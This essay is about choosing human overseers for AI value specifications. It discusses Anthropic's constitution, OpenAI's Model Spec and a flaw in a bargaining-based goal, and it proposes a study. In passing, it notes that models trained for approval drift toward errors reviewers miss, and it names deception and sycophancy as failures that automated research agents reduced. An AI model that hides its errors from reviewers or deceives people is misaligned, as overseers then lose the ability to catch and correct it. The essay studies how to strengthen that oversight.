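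A further problem with studies of personal goals is that people choose the goals themselves. *The humble path to progress* (2015) reports that the content of a goal predicts how much progress people make on it, and recommends goals connected to intrinsic aspirations, such as personal growth, over extrinsic ones, such as wealth. If people find it easier to make progress on good goals, someone who chooses well will seem skilled at reaching goals even if she is only average at it. This would create a correlation between skill at choosing goals and skill at reaching them that wouldn't exist if everyone pursued the same goals.

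None of these studies scores the same people on both reaching set goals and judging goals, so none provides a value for r. A direct test would assign everyone the same targets, as the delivery firm does with its 100 trips, and then ask them to review proposed rules. Some rules would contain a planted contradiction or have a consequence that the rule's author had already rejected, and others would have no known flaw. Several months later, participants would review the same rules, reordered and reworded, to give each person a stability score. To detect a correlation four times out of five, the test would need about 85 people if the correlation were 0.30, and about 460 if it were 0.13, the average for creative ideas.

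## Choosing people to check an AI's value specification

A *value specification* is a written statement of the values or goals that an AI system is meant to follow. Someone has to check it for mistakes, and a company might choose the people who are best at making AI systems behave as intended. Thomas Cederborg and Chi Nguyen gave a reason for caution in 2024, in response to the suggestion that humanity could wait for enhanced humans, more intelligent than anyone alive today, to work out what goal to give a very powerful AI. They think such people might be very good at making an AI pursue a specified goal but poor at analysing the goal itself.

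This could happen because achieving a goal and analysing it are different skills, and the first may be easier to enhance. It could also happen if the first project to enhance people successfully never tried to select for the ability to analyse goals. Ordinary hiring carries the same risk, since engineers chosen for their skill at training models may not have good judgement about what the models should value.

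People selected for being exceptionally good at achieving goals will, on average, be much less exceptional at analysing them, even if the two skills are somewhat correlated. Suppose a project selects people who are four standard deviations above the mean at achieving goals. They will average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean at analysing goals if the correlation is 0.43, and only about 0.5 if it is 0.13. If the project uses a drug or an implant instead of selection, the correlation in today's population is a poor guide, because the treatment might improve only one of the skills.

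### A goal with a flaw that went unnoticed

Cederborg and Nguyen's main example is a version of *coherent extrapolated volition*, a goal for AI that the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed. As Juggins summarizes it, the AI would do what people would want it to do if they knew everything it knew, thought as fast as it did, and understood themselves perfectly. Even such well-informed people might disagree, so in the version that Cederborg and Nguyen discuss, delegates negotiate in a parliament, and each delegate represents what one person would want under these conditions. The bargaining rules give a very large advantage to anyone who wants to hurt other people for its own sake, and this advantage increases with the severity of the harm they want to inflict.

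A simplified parliament with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose there are ten delegates. If they fail to agree, a lottery picks one of them, and the AI carries out that delegate's plan. Nine delegates have plans that would give everyone a good life, worth 10 points to each person. The tenth wants only to make the others suffer, and his plan would cost each of them 1,000 points. For each of the nine, a breakdown in the talks is worth

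0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−1,000) = −91

The nine would therefore accept any deal that leaves them with more than −91 points. The tenth delegate gains a point for every point that each of them loses, so he can expect 91 points from the lottery and will reject any deal that leaves the others with more than −91. The nine therefore can't negotiate a better result than −91, even though they outnumber him.

If the tenth delegate were merely greedy, and his plan left the others with nothing, a breakdown would be worth 9 points to each of them, and they would have little reason to make concessions. If his plan were ten times as cruel, a breakdown would be worth −991 points. Even if only one delegate in a hundred had the original cruel plan, a breakdown would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000, or −0.1 points, because the expected loss from that plan would cancel out everything the others would have gained.

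According to Cederborg and Nguyen, the flaw went unnoticed for many years, even though the proposal was fairly prominent. Part of the reason may be that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had designed the original negotiation to help one person who is unsure which of several ethical theories is right. Hardly anyone believes in a theory that demands as much suffering as possible for rival theories, so the advantage did no harm there. But in a population of billions, some people do want to hurt others. To find the flaw, a reviewer had to ask what would happen when the same rules applied to people instead of theories.

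Another of their examples comes from voting theory. The *Condorcet criterion* requires that an option win if it would beat every other option in a two-way majority vote. Suppose that 51 percent of people agree about everything and would slightly prefer that the other 49 percent suffer as much as possible. An AI that follows the criterion would have to make the minority suffer, because the criterion depends only on how many people prefer an option, not how strongly. In ordinary politics, a majority that tried this would face risks and losses that a powerful enough AI could remove.

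These examples show that people can overlook a disastrous flaw in a goal, but they are weaker evidence about which people do. Cederborg and Nguyen also say they know of nobody who analyses goals for AI full-time, so the flaw may have survived because few people looked for it rather than because those who looked lacked the skill. Nobody has compared the people who read the proposal and missed the flaw with the people who found it.

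In the comments, a reader objected that some researchers already design goals for AI. Cederborg conceded that this work can teach people to notice flaws in other people's proposals, though he doesn't think it can replace a project devoted to finding them. He was talking about people who design goals, not people who make AI systems pursue them. If he is right, experience designing goals may prepare someone better to check a value specification than experience training models.

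Cederborg and Nguyen point out that someone with no idea what a good goal would look like can still make a dangerous one less likely to be adopted by finding one serious flaw in it. But the reviewer does need to explain the flaw. They imagine a political majority that is about to lose power and wants to launch an AI with its favourite goal first. A specific account of how the goal would lead to horror might make some of that majority hesitate, but a vague feeling of unease probably wouldn't. People whose skill rests on knowledge they can't put into words would therefore be poor reviewers.

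### Who writes and checks current specifications

Juggins divides setting an AI's goals into three steps. People start with a broad idea, such as that the AI should be helpful, then write a detailed specification, and then turn that into something they can use in training. Checking whether the specification captures the idea means judging an attempt, while checking whether the idea itself is good means judging a target. Juggins says that in practice AI companies mostly decide for themselves what is best for their models, under some cultural and legal pressure.

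#### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic, an AI company, trains its Claude models on a value specification it calls a constitution. According to *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Amanda Askell wrote most of the document, and Joe Carlsmith wrote large parts and took the lead in revising a late draft. More than 30 other employees gave feedback, as did 16 named outside commenters, including a bishop, a priest, the philosopher Will MacAskill and the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that the outside experts came from fields such as law, psychology and philosophy. The constitution's acknowledgements don't mention any test of how well the commenters find flaws.

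Choosing reviewers from different fields makes sense if they notice different flaws. Two reviewers who each find 60 percent of the flaws in a draft will together find 84 percent if their findings are independent, but only 60 percent if they always find the same flaws. A company that picks the best reviewers could therefore end up with a worse panel than one that picks slightly weaker reviewers who miss different flaws.

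Several Claude models also commented on drafts, and they often wrote a first version of the text. Askell and colleagues want Claude to question anything in the document, and they hope to develop more formal ways of finding out where it disagrees. But if earlier training gave a model Anthropic's values, the model will tend to approve of a document that expresses them, whether or not they are good. Its objections should therefore be more informative than its approval.

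In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to promise to consult Askell and the latest Claude Opus, one of its most capable models, about any change to the constitution, and to say publicly if it overrides either of them. This could expose changes Anthropic made for convenience. It would be less useful for finding flaws that were there from the start, because Askell wrote most of the document and Claude learned from it.

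Drafting may also help people find flaws. Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, observes that different teams at a large company may shape different parts of a model's behaviour. Writing one document makes the company look at all of those parts together and notice where its commitments conflict. This is plausible, but it is based on an author's experience rather than a measurement. Authors may also miss some conflicts. Askell and colleagues expect that the constitution is unclear, incomplete or even contradictory in places, and that some of their current thinking may later look deeply wrong.

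#### OpenAI's Model Spec

More people work on the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can comment on it or propose changes. Dozens of people have written parts of it, and a broad group from different departments approves the final updates. OpenAI says it involves so many people because nobody can keep all the intended behaviour, the training process and the consequences in their head.

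OpenAI adds that people often reach real consensus once they have to write down the trade-offs precisely. Precise wording helps expose disagreements, but a group can also agree on a mistake. OpenAI has also published a set of test scenarios that measure how closely its models follow the Model Spec. These can show that a model has misunderstood a rule or that the wording is ambiguous. They can't show that the document's rules or aims are bad, because they only measure models against the document.

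The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the change was made because models need to understand human intentions and values in situations their instructions don't cover. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck.

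This change makes the checker's job harder in one respect. A reviewer can test a specific rule by imagining a case and seeing what the rule requires. What "care" requires is less clear, so two reviewers may approve the same word while expecting different behaviour. Examples can help, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and teach nothing about difficult cases. He is mainly judging an attempt, since he objects that the examples fail to teach what OpenAI wants them to teach.

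#### Asking the public

OpenAI has also consulted people outside the company. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, who didn't read the Model Spec. Each person saw between 5 and 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. The model's rankings agreed with people's rankings about 80 percent of the time. If this figure counts pairs of responses, as seems likely, a model that ranked at random would have agreed 50 percent of the time.

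The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI changed the Model Spec in response to some of them, after an internal review that also considered risks the participants hadn't seen, such as whether a more permissive rule would allow large-scale manipulation. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

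The survey is good evidence of what people like, but its standard is consensus, so it can't show whether the public or the Model Spec is right when they differ. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged each response in isolation. They could, for example, approve of erotic content without considering children's safety. A survey like this would probably also have missed the flaw in the parliament of delegates, because people can rank individual responses without working out what a whole set of rules would do, and the flaw appears only when someone does that.

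OpenAI compared two ways of turning the answers into proposed changes. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested new wording and tested whether it increased agreement. In the other, a researcher read the answers as a whole and proposed changes. The researcher realised from one conversation that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that companies shouldn't yet leave this step to a model.

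Juggins describes a more ambitious plan by Leike, in which small groups of randomly chosen people would learn about a question of values, discuss it with help from AI, and reach a decision. Developers would then train a model on recordings of these discussions to simulate similar ones about new questions. A lottery doesn't select for skill at judging goals, so the members would start with average skill. The case for a lottery is that the decision affects everyone. A company could ask such a group what people value, but might still need unusually skilled reviewers to check whether a specification would deliver it.

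### How accurate overseers are

An *overseer* is a person who checks an AI system's output or its value specification. To find out whether people who do a task well make better overseers, researchers would have to score people on the task and then count the known errors each person finds in an AI system's attempts at it. No study seems to have done this with people who check value specifications. OpenAI's survey recorded people's preferences but not their skill, and its test scenarios score models rather than the people who wrote the rules.

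The closest evidence comes from people checking other people's work. In Kruger and Dunning's experiment, the estimated correlation between students' grammar skill and their accuracy at grading classmates was about 0.27. There are two reasons to expect a weaker link when people oversee AI. First, students who know the usual grammar mistakes have often made them themselves, but an AI system may make mistakes that no person would. Second, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, training a system to win reviewers' approval shifts its errors toward those that reviewers tend to miss. If skilled producers tend to miss the same errors as other reviewers, their skill will help them less in finding the ones that remain.

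A company could get some evidence with little extra work. Before it circulates a new draft of its value specification, it could insert a few contradictory or harmful rules, record who notices them, and remove them before anyone approves the draft. Dozens of people already comment on the Model Spec, and the company knows what most of them have produced. The company should tell commenters in advance that a draft may contain such rules, and they would have to comment independently so that one person's comment doesn't alert the rest.

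### Comparisons with AI models

In recent results, AI models look much better at producing safety research than at judging it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues describe AI agents that worked as researchers at Anthropic. In small open models, the agents reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

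In the same month, Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, a test in which a model picks the better of two safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans. Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026). Two scored near chance, and one scored below it.

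Even 60 percent is hardly better than guessing. It is about 55 pairs out of 92, and someone who guessed on every pair would get at least that many right about 4 percent of the time. The best of several guessers would do so more often. The labels also reflect expert consensus, so a model might score badly because its judgments about what makes research promising differ from the experts', and its judgments might sometimes be right.

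The two results may differ more because of the tasks than because of the skills. The agents worked on failures they could measure, so presumably they could try an idea and drop it if the numbers didn't improve. A planner would also seem skilled if she could time ten routes before submitting one. Someone judging a proposal, however, has to predict how the research will turn out. A fair comparison of the two skills would require the same models to write proposals without testing them, then judge other proposals on the same subjects.

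Neither result shows whether the models that produce the best research are also the best judges of it. Liu, Liu and Cohan found that models that write better responses also tend to be better at judging them. But the correlation across all models can be strong even if better producers are worse judges among models of the same age, as a hypothetical example with four models shows.

| Model | Generation score | Evaluation score |
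|---|---|---|
| Older model A | 20 | 45 |
| Older model B | 30 | 35 |
| Newer model C | 70 | 85 |
| Newer model D | 80 | 75 |

The correlation between producing and judging across all four models is 0.90, because the newer models are better at both. But B produces better work than A and is a worse judge, and the same is true of D compared with C. Someone who chose between C and D by the quality of their work would therefore pick the worse judge.

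People who apply for the same job are more like C and D than like A and D. A narrower range of scores would weaken the correlation even if the same straight line fit the whole range. If the correlation is 0.90 across a wide range of models, it falls to about 0.38 among models whose generation scores are a fifth as spread out.

A correlation across models need not hold across people for other reasons too. Developers train many models to produce responses that people prefer, and researchers then score the models as judges by whether they choose the responses that people prefer, so a model that has learned people's taste will do well at both. Models from one company may also share much of their training data, so twenty models can provide much less evidence than twenty unrelated people. People also specialise. A surgeon may spend 20 years operating and almost no time assessing other surgeons,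 while a model's training usually includes examples of many kinds of work. For the same reasons, a weak correlation across models wouldn't show that the link is weak in people.

Cederborg and Nguyen raise a separate problem with having AI models check goals. To help people get what they want, a model needs some interpretation of what "they" want, including rules for what to do when they disagree, such as the parliament's bargaining rules. A model that had learned to handle disagreements this way might miss flaws in a goal that used the same rules. Cederborg and Nguyen still think that a carefully built assistant could help, for example one that is no smarter than people but approaches problems from an unusual angle.

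### A proposed study

The following proposed study would test whether people who write good value specifications are also good at finding flaws in other people's specifications and in the aims behind them.

Suppose the delivery firm wants an AI system to assign routes to its drivers. The aim is to deliver parcels on time without anyone driving dangerously or working beyond the legal limit. The researchers give every participant this aim and two hours to write a page of rules for the system. They have also prepared 50 situations, such as a driver falling ill halfway through her route, and settled in advance which decisions would meet the aim. Two readers independently apply each participant's rules to every situation. The generation score is the share of situations in which both readers reach a decision that meets the aim.

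This scoring method follows one of OpenAI's principles for the Model Spec, that a reader should be able to apply a rule to a realistic case and get an answer that another reader recognises as clearly acceptable or unacceptable. With 460 participants, the readers would have to make 46,000 decisions, so AI models would have to make most of them. OpenAI found that the result of applying a specification depends partly on which model applies it. The two readers should therefore be models from different companies, and people should check a sample of their decisions.

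On another day, the participants read 24 short drafts that other people wrote. Half contain a planted flaw. For example, one draft might tell the system to skip any stop that would make the next delivery late, which could leave customers on remote farms without parcels for months. Participants decide whether each draft is flawed and, if so, explain what would go wrong. Identifying a flawed draft counts as a hit only if the explanation is right.

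They also read 24 aims, half of which contain a planted contradiction or have a consequence that the aim's author has already rejected. One aim might be to minimise complaints, which the system could achieve by hiding the complaints form. Another might let drivers negotiate over routes and, if they can't agree, have a randomly chosen driver decide for everyone. This repeats the flaw in the parliament, because a driver who threatens to choose terrible routes for the others will get the most concessions.

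Researchers can only plant flaws they have thought of, and these may be easier to notice than the ones that matter most. Some of the planted flaws should therefore come from real proposals in which they went unnoticed for a long time. The researchers should also expect participants to find real flaws in drafts that were supposed to be sound. If independent checkers confirm these flaws, the researchers should count them as hits instead of false alarms.

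Finally, participants take a test of general ability. The sample should include people who train AI models, lawyers, philosophers and people with no relevant experience, because testing only successful specialists would make any relation between producing solutions and judging them look weaker than it is.

A random half of the participants could judge the drafts and aims before writing anything. If those who wrote first find more flaws, that would support Cederborg's concession that designing goals teaches people to notice flaws. With 230 people in each half, the study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Two hours of writing is very little practice, though, so a null result wouldn't show that years of practice don't help.

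#### How many people it needs

The number of people needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation r, with the usual 5 percent significance level, is about

n = (2.80 / arctanh(r))² + 3

where arctanh is the inverse of the hyperbolic tangent. This gives about 460 people if r is 0.13, as for creative ideas, and about 40 if r is 0.43, as in the round-robin experiment on emotions.

Noisy tests increase the sample size needed. If the true correlation is 0.13 and the tests have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.08, and the study will need about 1,300 people. Using longer tests may cost less than recruiting more people.

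A study of 40 people would also be inconclusive if the observed correlation were zero, because the 95 percent interval would run from about -0.31 to 0.31 and a useful link could still exist. With 460 people, the interval would run from -0.09 to 0.09, which would rule out any link strong enough to be useful.

Taking general ability into account also requires more than 40 people. Suppose the correlation between drafting and finding flaws is 0.43, and general ability correlates at 0.5 with each. Among people of equal general ability, the correlation would be (0.43 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.24, and researchers would need about 135 people to detect it. The full 460 would be enough for this. They would also be enough to test whether drafting skill correlates more strongly with finding flaws in drafts than with finding flaws in aims, if the difference is fairly large.

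#### What each result would imply

| Result | What it would imply for choosing overseers |
|---|---|
| Good drafters find more flaws in both drafts and aims, even among people of equal general ability | Skill at drafting is useful evidence for both jobs |
| Good drafters find more flaws in drafts but not in aims | Good drafters should check the wording, and a separate test should decide who checks the aims |
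| Good drafters find more flaws, but not among people of equal general ability | A test of general ability could replace a record of good drafting |
| Drafting is almost unrelated to finding flaws | Companies should ignore drafting skill and consider people who have never written a specification |
| Good drafters find fewer flaws in aims | Drafters should not have the final say on aims, at least until researchers know why |

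Testing candidates directly on finding flaws would usually be a better way to choose overseers than judging them by their drafting skill, even if the two skills proved to be strongly correlated. A strong correlation would be most useful for deciding whom to invite to take the test, or for choosing overseers when a company has no time to give one.

If the link between skill at drafting and skill at judging disappeared among people of equal general ability, a good drafting record would still suggest a good overseer, because it would indicate general ability. But relying on that record would exclude able people who had never had the chance to write a specification.

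If skill at finding flaws in drafts correlates strongly with skill at finding flaws in aims, a company could give candidates whichever test is easier to write and score, and trust the same people with both jobs. If the correlation is weak, a reviewer's record of catching dozens of badly worded rules is, alone, little reason to trust her approval of the rules' aims.
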